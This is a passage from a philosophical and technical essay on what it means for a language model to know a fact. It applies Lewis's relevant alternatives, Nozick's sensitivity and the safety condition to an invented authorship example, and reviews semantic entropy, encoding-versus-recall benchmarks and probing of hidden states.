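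Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, call it bad news that knowledge is so elusive. A committed fallibilist will say that merely mentioning a wild possibility doesn't make it relevant. Lewis granted that this led to a standoff. His Rule of Attention is meant to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible while people are listening to them, and anyone who finds them easy to resist doesn't need the explanation.

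The consequence is stranger for a model than for a person. Two engineers could agree that the model knows who wrote the novel, and a third could make their sentence false by mentioning forgery, although nothing about the model had changed. On Lewis's view, this happens because the standard for truly saying "the model knows" changes with the conversation, not because the model has lost information.

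### Sensitivity

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which abridges a book of 1981, approaches the problem through what the subject would have believed if things had been different. Besides having a true belief that p, S has to meet two conditions. If p were false, S would not believe that p, and if p were true, S would believe it. Philosophers now call the former sensitivity and the latter adherence. In symbols, with B(p) for "S believes that p" and □→ for "if … were so, … would be so", they are

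¬p □→ ¬B(p) and p □→ B(p).

Sensitivity concerns only the closest worlds in which p is false, so a more distant world in which a demon deceives everyone makes no difference. Suppose someone sees a colleague driving a Ford and concludes that somebody in the office owns one. The colleague doesn't own the car, but a stranger in the office happens to own a Ford. The belief is true but insensitive, because the observer would have held it even if the stranger hadn't owned one.

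Adherence excludes a different kind of luck. Suppose scientists keep a person in a tank and stimulate the person's brain to produce the true belief that they are in a tank. The person wouldn't have this belief outside the tank, so it is sensitive. But the scientists could just as easily have produced the opposite belief, so the person would not reliably believe the truth even while in the tank.

As it stands, the sensitivity condition is too strict. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and knows that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Nozick's remedy was to consider only cases in which the subject uses the same method to form the belief. If the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill.

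Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, objects that Nozick gives no principled way to identify the method. The grandmother's method could be described as "eyesight" or as "watching her grandson zip around". With a broad description, one can easily invent cases in which she would have gone wrong using the same method. If the description is narrow enough to include the zipping around, she sees the same thing even in the worlds where he is ill, so no belief is ever sensitive.

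Sensitivity, like Dretske's view, violates closure. Nozick, sitting in Jerusalem, would not have believed he was there if he had been in the next town. But if he had been in a tank near Alpha Centauri, he would still have believed he wasn't. On this account, he therefore knows that he is in Jerusalem but doesn't know that he is not in the tank. Nozick accepted this and thought it explained why people find scepticism tempting without giving up everyday knowledge. Sensitivity is also not a useful test of mathematical knowledge, since mathematical truths hold in every possible world.

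### Safety

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the main defenders of this condition are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, and each states it differently. Sosa's early version is B(p) □→ p, meaning that if someone were to believe p, p would be true.

Safety looks like the contrapositive of sensitivity, but conditionals of this kind do not imply their contrapositives. Suppose Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, since he might have been happy to go without her. In the zoo case, the parent is fooled in the closest worlds with painted mules, so the belief that the animals are not painted mules is insensitive. But if no zoo would paint a mule, those worlds are not close, and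 the belief is safe. Safety theorists can therefore hold that the parent knows both that the animals are zebras and that they are not painted mules, and most of them regard this as a great advantage.

Williamson's condition is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He does not offer it as a test for knowledge, because deciding which cases are similar enough already relies on judgements about who knows what. Pritchard's version is more like a test. It requires the belief to be true in all very close worlds, and in most other nearby worlds, in which the subject forms it in the same way. Pritchard therefore allows a few errors in nearby worlds that are not very close, while Williamson and Sosa allow none in any close world.

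The standard difficulty involves a broken calculator, an example from Pritchard that Zhao discusses in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*. Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that produces random numbers, and by chance it displays 156. The belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, since it is true in every world, yet Mathema was obviously lucky to get the right answer. Pritchard replies by considering every belief that the same method would have produced in nearby worlds, including the belief that 12 × 13 = 157. Zhao calls this the globalized version of safety.

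The globalized version can be too demanding. In an example from Sven Bernecker, the customers in a football bar always know who won a game but often get the score wrong. One of them tells Mia that the game was a draw. She seems to know this, although the same customer could easily have told her a wrong score. Her belief passes if the method is "being told that the game was a draw" but fails if it is "asking a customer about the game".

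When nothing else settles which description to use, Grundmann suggests asking what people intend to rely on. Someone who looks at a clock during the one minute a day when it works intends to rely on a clock that works all day, and this one doesn't. Zhao doubts that any choice of method will give the right verdict in every case, but Grundmann's suggestion at least prevents people from choosing a description just because it gives the answer they want.

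### Substitutes for experience, method and closeness

None of these philosophers was writing about language models. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies the safety condition to machine learning and treats the closeness of worlds as a distance between them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes "truth-tracking profiles" for language models. Lewis's rules need more adapting because they start from the subject's experience and memory.

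Lewis's test requires only some feature of the subject that either matches or fails to match from world to world, so the local state, made up of the weights and the context, can replace experience. Lewis told readers who believed in other basic evidence, such as extrasensory perception, to include it. Once the local state replaces experience, his definition is the same as the local-state definition, except that it leaves out the worlds that people may properly ignore.

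Sensitivity and safety are conditions on beliefs, so we also need a stand-in for belief. For the moment a printed answer can serve.

The method is harder to specify. Suppose we describe it narrowly, as running these exact weights on this exact prompt at temperature zero. The model then prints "Adams" in every world where it uses the method, including worlds in which Clark wrote the novel, so no answer could be sensitive. The safety condition, by contrast, becomes almost impossible to fail. The method can yield only "Adams", and if nobody else could easily have written the novel, that answer is safe however the model came by it.

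A very broad description of the method, such as "answering questions", is no better, because a mistake about chess openings would then make the answer about the novel unsafe. Following Grundmann, we might ask what users rely on. Someone who asks a model who wrote a novel is presumably relying on it to know who wrote novels in general, not just this one, but not to know everything. The method should also include training, because otherwise the facts about who wrote what can't influence the answer, and sensitivity makes no sense.

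That leaves closeness. There are at least four ways in which things might have gone differently for the model while Adams remained the author:

- **Another sample.** Only the random numbers change. This is about as close as a world can be.
- **A paraphrase.** The user words the question differently. Since users rely on the model for the fact and not for a form of words, this too is close, provided the new wording isn't a riddle.
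- **A different training order.** The model sees the same text in another sequence and ends up with different weights. For a finished model this is history, but it could easily have happened.
- **A corpus with a common error.** One careless page names Clark and others copy it. How close this is depends on how people compile such pages.

"Adams" is still the right answer in all four possibilities, so none of them could make the model's belief about who wrote the novel false. They matter only to the globalized version of safety, and only if the model would have named someone else rather than given no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who sees a car coming but could easily have been looking at a squirrel. That person still knows the car is coming. Similarly, the model's actual answer may be perfectly safe if a different training order would have led it to answer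 "I don't know", but it looks much worse if that order would have led it to name Baker.

For Lewis and for the local-state definition, the world that could undermine the model's knowledge is instead one in which Clark wrote the novel and the model is in exactly its current state. Drawing more samples or rewording the question cannot directly show whether that world is possible.

### A lucky answer

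Suppose a publisher issued twenty anonymous novels, and Adams wrote one of them. A careless website credits Adams with all twenty, other sites copy it, and a developer trains a model on these sites. The model answers "Adams" every time it is asked who wrote the novel that is really his, however the question is worded. Suppose also that the publisher commissioned that novel from Adams, who was never likely to refuse, and that Clark would have written it if Adams had refused.

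| Condition | Does the answer pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alternatives | No | Clark would have written the novel if Adams had not, and the model can't rule Clark out |
| Lewis's rules | No | A world where Clark wrote it resembles what really happened with the other nineteen |
| Sensitivity | No | If Clark had written it, the website would still name Adams, and so would the model |
| Safety, this answer only | Yes | Clark's writing it was never a close possibility |
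| Safety, all answers about authors | No | The model wrongly names Adams for the other nineteen |

If the website had instead copied the authors' names from the publisher's accurate ledger, the answer would have passed every test, even though the model would have printed the same word with the same confidence.

The narrow version of safety gives the wrong result here, and the same problem affects most questions about the past. Once someone has written a book, few small changes to the world would make anyone else its author, so nearly any correct answer about who wrote it, even a guess, is safe in the narrow sense. Safety is useful for judging models only if it also covers answers to other questions of the same kind.

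The case also counts against simpler definitions. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) includes one under which a model knows that p if p is true and the model believes it, where belief involves high confidence in p compared with its rivals. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell, whose view this definition is based on, argued that lucky guesses aren't knowledge because a guess is not a belief. But the model in the example isn't guessing. It is as confident as a model can be, and the luck comes from the website.

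Other writers have noticed this kind of luck in AI systems. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports systems that acted correctly but explained their actions incorrectly, and classes this as epistemic luck. In those cases the faulty explanation reveals the luck, but the model that names Adams may show no sign of it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* defines a hallucination as an output that the system's evidence does not support, so a hallucination can be true by accident. It then restricts knowledge to contexts free of sceptical doubts and Gettier cases, which leaves open how to tell whether a given answer belongs to such a context.

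### One wrong entry in a hundred

Now suppose the corpus takes its author attributions from a reference book in which one entry in a hundred is wrong, and nobody knows which ones. The entry for this novel is correct. Does the model know that Adams wrote it?

Lewis's treatment of lotteries suggests that we may not ignore the possibility that a particular entry is wrong in a book that contains errors. He holds that nobody knows their ticket will lose, however long the odds, because the possibility that it wins resembles the possibility that some other ticket wins, and one of those possibilities is actual. An error in the entry likewise resembles the book's actual errors. But the resemblance matters only when it is salient. Lewis says we know that poor Bill, who gambles away all his spare cash, will never be rich. This implies that Bill will lose the lottery, and we may ignore the chance that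 he wins as long as we are thinking about his habits and not his tickets. So someone who praises a model for being right about authors 99% of the time has drawn attention to the other 1%, and may no longer be able to say truly that it knows who wrote a particular book.

Safety theorists care about how close an error is, which differs from how probable it is. As *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) explains Pritchard's distinction, an improbable event can be close if only a small change would have brought it about, while a fairly probable one can be remote. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Adams", a probability of 0.99 and "Baker" 0.01, and samples its reply. A different random number would have produced the false reply, so by Pritchard's standard the false reply is very close and the correct one is unsafe. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the problem without giving the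 model any new information. Safety therefore seems better suited to judging a reply than what the weights contain.

Fallibilists think knowledge doesn't require eliminating the last 1% chance of error. In *Possibly False Knowledge*, Worsnip (2015) argues that people can know that p even when it is possible, for them, that p is false. Many philosophers of language disagree, holding that "it's possible that not-p" is true only if the speaker doesn't know that p. This would explain why "I know that Adams wrote it, but it's possible that Adams didn't" sounds so bad. Worsnip agrees that the sentence is false whenever anyone says it, but offers a different explanation and argues that theirs makes wrong predictions about related cases.

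If Worsnip is right, a model could know that Adams wrote the novel even while a world in which Clark wrote it remained open and relevant. Accepting this would mean giving up the possible-worlds definition, not just adjusting A. A fallibilist would also need a replacement definition, and a probability threshold alone is not enough. If a probability of 99% were enough for knowledge, someone holding one ticket in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one prize would know that the ticket would lose.

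Infallibilists like Lewis can still take the stakes into account. Under the Rule of Belief, less suspicion is needed to make a possibility relevant when a mistake would be disastrous. People at a pub quiz may ignore a faint rumour that Clark wrote the novel, but a court deciding who receives the royalties may not. Even a court may ignore some possibilities. Lewis's jurors need not consider whether a trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. Similarly, the court deciding the royalties need not consider whether a ledger was forged if nobody had a reason to forge one.

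## What a model's answers show about the possibilities it leaves open

We can't inspect every run that would leave a model in its present state, but we can ask it the same question many times. If it names Adams every time, it seems to have ruled out the other authors, but if it sometimes names Baker, it seems to leave Baker open. We can therefore use the authors it keeps naming as an estimate, Ê, of the set of open possibilities, E.

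The estimate can include too few possibilities or too many. The model trained on the careless website always answered "Adams", although it would have been in the same state if Clark had written the novel. A model pressured by a user may name Clark even though its weights rule Clark out.

### A hundred answers to one question

Suppose a tester asks a model who wrote the novel 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time and at a temperature above zero. The model gives four different replies.

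| Reply | Times given | Author named |
|---|---|---|
| "Adams" | 50 | Adams |
| "Adams wrote it." | 30 | Adams |
| "The author is Adams." | 10 | Adams |
| "Baker" | 10 | Baker |

Entropy measures how widely the replies are spread. If the replies have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is zero when every reply is the same. For the four strings, the terms are 0.500, 0.521, 0.332 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.69 bits. If the tester first groups the replies by meaning, Adams has a share of 0.9 and Baker 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. Most of the original spread was in the phrasing and had nothing to do with who wrote the book.

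The tester still has to decide how rare a rival answer must be to count as ruled out. With a threshold of 5%, Baker remains a possibility, so Ê = {Adams, Baker} and the model doesn't know that Adams wrote the novel. With a threshold of 15%, Ê = {Adams} and the model does know this. Lewis's Rule of Belief suggests setting the threshold according to the stakes, so a court would use the lower threshold and a pub quiz the higher one.

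A fixed threshold can rule out every answer. If the model named ten authors ten times each, a 15% threshold would leave Ê empty. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, the model would then absurdly count as knowing every proposition about the authorship. A safer rule is to keep the most frequent answers until they cover a fixed share of the replies, such as 95%. In the original example, the tester would then keep both Adams and Baker, because Adams alone covers only 90%.

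Even with 100 replies, the estimated rates are imprecise. Ten of the 100 replies name Baker, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, so the sample doesn't settle whether Baker's true rate is below a 15% threshold. No reply names Clark, but Clark's true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Researchers often draw only ten replies, because sampling takes a lot of computation. A model that names Baker a tenth of the time will fail to name Baker in about 35% of such tests. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that small samples make models look more certain than they are. The paper corrects for this with a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey has missed. If ten replies name Adams eight times, Baker once and Clark once,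 two of the ten replies give answers seen only once. The standard formula estimates that the answers seen so far account for 80% of the model's probability, so there may well be a fourth author whom the model has not yet named.

The tester also has to vary the wording of the question. Suppose the tester used five wordings, 20 times each, and all ten replies naming Baker came from the same wording. Baker's share is then 50% for that wording and zero for the other four, so the overall share of 10% doesn't match the share for any single wording.

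### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, which is entropy over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model which protein the drug sotorasib targets, it named the right variant on some runs and a wrong one on others.

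They drew ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if a second language model judged that each entailed the other. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings and 50% by chance. A version that counts the answers in each group, like the example above, did about as well as one that uses the model's own probabilities.

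Grouping answers is harder than the example suggests. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' program put these into separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same failure with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

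On the possible-worlds account, the answers "1 October 1998" and "1998" don't conflict, because every world in which the launch was on 1 October 1998 is also a world in which it was in 1998. If a model gives the full date six times and only the year four times, all ten answers place the launch in 1998, and they provide no evidence that the model leaves any other year open.

Semantic entropy is still competitive but no longer the best method. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty and found that two other methods, which also compare sampled answers, did best overall. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 539 questions, each in three versions. The first version had one right answer, the second accepted any of several, and the third left out information needed to answer it. Each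 method's score measures how much accuracy improved when the answers it rated most uncertain were discarded, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer, while the best method scored 0.644. Its score fell to 0.429 on questions with several right answers, because a model that knows several desert animals will name different ones on different runs and look uncertain. It scored 0.444 on a mixture of clear and incomplete questions, because the models almost never asked for the missing information and tended to stick to one reading, which made them look certain. When the test included all three kinds of question, semantic entropy scored 0.425 and the best method scored 0.426.

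Other tests have been less favourable. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) evaluated 46 measures of uncertainty on three small and now old models, and found that their link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

The most serious problem in deciding whether a model knows something is unanimous error, where all its sampled answers agree but are wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58% of the time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some sets of questions, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed. Ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors. *HACK* (2025) reports that when models answered incorrectly despite knowing the answer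 by the paper's test, they did so with high certainty in between 9% and 43% of cases.

If a model names Baker 100 times out of 100, then Ê = {Baker}, which leaves out the actual world. E always includes the actual world, so Ê cannot be E in this case. At best, Ê shows what the model believes, if models have beliefs.

### From probabilities of words to probabilities of worlds

Adams's 90% share is the probability that the model's reply will name Adams, not the probability that Adams wrote the book. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) helps to show the difference by describing text generation in terms of possible worlds. For a system that answers questions, these "worlds" are the strings it might produce, and a proposition about the answer is a set of strings with the same meaning. The strings that name Adams have a combined probability of 90%, but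 Clark may still have written the novel.

*Semantic Energy* states two assumptions under which the spread of a model's answers would accurately represent its uncertainty: the training text matches the real world, and the model reproduces the patterns in that text without bias. The careless website violates the first assumption, and a model too small to keep Adams's books apart from Baker's violates the second.

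Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes a way to estimate how likely a claim is to be true from the probabilities a model gives to different wordings of it. In a medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. A model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 with one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 with an equivalent prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. Dixon then uses cases with known answers to measure how the model's figures relate to the true probabilities. In the example, a total of 0.60 for urgent wording becomes a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent.

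A tester could collect many questions about who wrote a novel, choosing those where the model names the same author in about 90% of its replies, and count how often that author is correct. If the figure is 80%, then an author named in 90% of replies to a new question is about 80% likely to be correct, provided the new question resembles the old ones. A tester who already knows that a website has mixed up a publisher's authors should treat that publisher's books separately.

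Instructions, among other things, can change a model's replies without giving it any information about who wrote the novel. If a developer tells the model always to give a name, it will sometimes guess when it would otherwise have said that it didn't know.

The sampling settings matter just as much. Suppose that each answer is a single token and that at temperature 1 the model gives "Adams" a probability of 0.9 and "Baker" 0.1. Baker's share falls to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2, so the tester can move Baker above or below both thresholds by changing only the temperature. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. With that setting, a model that gave "Adams" 0.92 and "Baker" 0.08 would never answer "Baker".

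Ambiguity causes a different error. A model asked who wrote *Rage* might name Woodward half the time and Kellerman the other half, even though it knows who wrote each book of that title. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that varied answers are often a misleading sign of ambiguity, since they may also reflect gaps in what the model knows, and proposes examining the possible readings of the question directly. A tester measuring knowledge should settle which book the question is about before counting answers.

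### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

A wrong answer doesn't show that the weights lack the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding (storing a fact in the weights) from recall (producing it when asked). Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage, which is cut off just before the answer, typically after about 100 words. In the other, a question about the fact replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more questions test knowledge. Two of these ask for the item that comes later in the passage, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two ask the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

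Calderon and colleagues sampled eight replies to each question from each of 13 models. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable replies were correct. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passed all four knowledge questions. They asked the knowledge questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They asked the encoding questions only without thinking, so that a model couldn't pass by working the answer out.

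The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11–12% with thinking. Size mainly affected encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a larger share of the errors in the larger models.

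Models recalled rare facts less often than popular ones, even when they had encoded both. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. A model that names the wrong author for an obscure novel may therefore still have the right one encoded in its weights.

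Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, a milder form of what earlier researchers called the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, however, nine of the 13 models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Ordinary changes of phrasing made no significant difference, unlike the riddles Ghosh and colleagues used.

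Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2.

By the local-state definition, thinking can't give a model new information about the world unless the model uses a search tool. The intermediate text depends only on the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling, and the random numbers have nothing to do with where Oasis played. Any world that was open before the model started thinking is therefore still open afterwards. If thinking reliably leads to the right answer, the information was already in the weights or the prompt, though the model may have inferred the answer from other facts instead of having it stored.

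The encoding test is less clear-cut, because the passage can help identify the answer. Suppose the weights leave open both Adams and Baker, and the passage mentions that the author was a sailor, which rules out Baker in every run. The model may then complete the passage with "Adams" even though the weights alone didn't rule out Baker. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer estimate of what the weights contain would take the model's success rate and subtract that of a reader who had the passage but had never come across the fact.

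### Cues and rewards

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a much smaller hint, starting the reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model complete it. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the benefit didn't come merely from starting the reply for them.

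But a first token can reveal the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after learning that the host city starts with P. The problem is extreme in our example, because only one of Adams, Baker and Clark begins with A. Given that letter, a model whose weights carried no information about the author could still complete the name correctly.

Sok and colleagues ran two checks on how far this explained their results. First, they had models reason to an answer 16 times without any cue. Llama 3.1 8B reached the correct answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Second, they gave four models two first tokens for each question, one correct and one taken from another question of the same type, matched for the probability the model had originally assigned them. The models continued the correct token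 more confidently on about 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

So the cue often draws on something already in the weights, though 60–67% is too close to chance to show that a model has any particular fact. The models also couldn't easily use this information without help. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it usually continued from its own wrong first character more confidently than from the correct one.

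Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs, can improve recall more permanently. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on different facts without letting them reason first. The average relative gain in accuracy was about 27%. On one set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%. None of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, a harder set on which they had started at around 4–5%.

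Yang and colleagues argue that the training took correct answers each model had been unlikely to give and made them its most likely ones. After training, one or two samples contained the correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones.

The study also included questions whose correct answer had not appeared once in 128 samples before training. The trained models answered 6–13% of these correctly on the first try. A tester who used 128 samples as the threshold would have concluded that the original model had ruled out the true answer. Some of these successes may come from better guesses about what kind of answer is expected. But if even part of the gain comes from facts already in the weights, an answer's absence from 128 replies doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

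### Some contexts or all of them

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in one context, but as known only if it succeeds in every tested context. The standard for encoding is closer to the containment definition. No context can remove information from the weights, so they may contain a fact even if the model fails in one context, and a single success can support the claim that they do.

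A model's success in one context is weak evidence that its weights rule out the alternatives, because it may also produce falsehoods in other contexts. Suppose one passage leads it to name Adams as the author and another, equally natural, leads it to name Baker. Each answer would then count as evidence that the weights rule out every other author, but they can't rule out everyone except Adams and also everyone except Baker. A tester should therefore also try equally helpful passages for the rival answers. If the model completes those just as readily, its success with Adams shows very little.

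Requiring success in every context is closer to what users want, since people who say that a model knows who wrote a novel usually expect it to tell them when they ask. This standard fits explicit knowledge, which the model can compute and return as an answer. The standard can't literally cover every context, because almost any model will fail when the question is posed as a riddle or the user applies enough pressure. Grundmann's advice about methods suggests limiting it to the ordinary questions that users rely on a model to answer.

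Neither standard fully measures containment, because both score only whether the answer is correct. A model that learned from the careless website could pass all ten WikiProfile questions about the novel that Adams really wrote. The tests of encoding and recall show how firmly a model has stored an answer and how easily a user can retrieve it, but not whether the answer depends on the facts.

### What text alone cannot reveal

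In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove a limit on what answers can reveal. They imagine asking a model what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. In one world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and the model should decline to answer. Suppose the model's reply depends only on the question, and it must behave correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in each world. It would then have to give the conclusion and decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε each. If ε is below one half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such model exists.

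The proof assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. If the study existed, other papers would probably cite it, which would change the training text and therefore the weights. The proof applies only when no trace of the study reached the model, and in that case the model doesn't know whether the study exists.

Their second result is that training on a supervisor's rewards can't teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other if the supervisor sees only the reply and lacks the resources to check it. In that case, a correct report and a plausible invention get the same reward.

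Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In Mason and Anand's experiments with four model families, stated confidence did worse than chance at separating right answers from inventions, because the models tended to report the highest confidence in plausible inventions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.28 and 0.36, while the entropy of the models' token probabilities scored 0.757. Mason and Anand therefore want developers to publish those probabilities along with the text. Repeated sampling, as in the counting version of semantic entropy, recovers part of the same information from text alone.

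But more samples or published probabilities may not distinguish a model trained on the careless website from one trained on the publisher's ledger if the tester asks only about the one novel Adams really wrote. The two models would answer differently about the other nineteen, but the tester would need the ledger, or something equally reliable, to tell which model was right.

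## What a model's internal states show

A tester who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether the model lacks a fact or has it but doesn't produce it. If the model is open, the tester can also examine its hidden states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers in those states.

There is a general reason to look there. At temperature zero, the weights and the context determine the hidden states, and the hidden states and the output layer determine the answer. Each step can lose information about the world but can't add any, so

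E(weights, context) ⊆ E(hidden states, output layer) ⊆ E(answer).

If an answer rules out a world, the hidden states and output layer rule it out too, but they can also rule out worlds that the answer doesn't. If a model outputs "Yes" to every question, its answers rule out nothing, yet its hidden states may differ between true statements and false ones.

### Reading a set of situations

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to read open possibilities from hidden states. It borrowed from linguistics the idea of an information state, the set of situations that a text leaves open. Each new sentence usually shrinks the set. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out every situation in which the chest contains an apple, although it doesn't mention apples. It leaves open whether anyone has eaten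 an apple.

Let I be the set of situations consistent with a text. Relative to I, a proposition p is true if it holds in every situation in I (I ⊆ p), false if it holds in none of them, and unknown otherwise. The condition for truth is the possible-worlds test for knowledge, applied to a text instead of a knower.

Li and colleagues took BART and T5, two language models that are tiny by present standards, and trained both further on two kinds of text. They then froze the weights and trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, to recover the label of each proposition. The Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Because these texts fully describe the starting point, only one situation is compatible with them and nothing is unknown. The TextWorld texts come from a text adventure game in which the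 player may not have explored everything, so it can be unknown whether, for example, an old key fits a door.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which every label was right, first for whole situations and then for single items (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects).

| | Alchemy, whole situation | Alchemy, single items | TextWorld, whole situation | TextWorld, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
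| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |

The TextWorld result is more convincing. In Alchemy, someone who ignored all the instructions would get 63% of the beakers right, so the probe's 75% is a modest gain. The probe got the whole situation right only about one time in seven.

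These experiments concern the content of a text, which may be false, rather than facts stored in the weights, such as who wrote a novel. They also require researchers to fix a list of propositions in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes later work by Feng and colleagues that partly removes this limit by combining probes for names and countries into propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

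Other work casts doubt on the idea that a model keeps a running record of the situation. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, removes them or moves them. In CodeLlama 13B, they used probes to predict which box held each object from the hidden state at the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, accuracy stayed below 30%, with about 12% expected by chance. When the probes predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question asked about, accuracy was close to 90%, with 50% expected by chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the question is clear and don't update a record of all the boxes as they go.

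This makes no difference to what the model knows under the local-state definition, since the whole text is still in its context. But it means a failed probe proves less, because a probe may find nothing about a box nobody has asked about, even though the model would answer correctly if asked.

### Hidden knowledge

For facts in the weights, the central study is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked whether models have more factual knowledge than their outputs show, which first required a way to measure both on one scale. Their measure starts from a list of candidate answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and a method of scoring them. It then looks at every pair of one correct and one wrong answer:

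K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

By this measure, a model has full knowledge of the answer if K = 1. The complete definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

External scores may use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges a proposed answer correct, known as P(True). The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state the model computes from the question and candidate answer together. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score does.

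Suppose that Adams wrote a certain novel and that a tester scores two correct forms of the name and three wrong names.

| Candidate | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adams" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| "J. Adams" | Yes | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| "Baker" | No | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| "Clark" | No | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| "Davis" | No | 0.01 | 0.30 |

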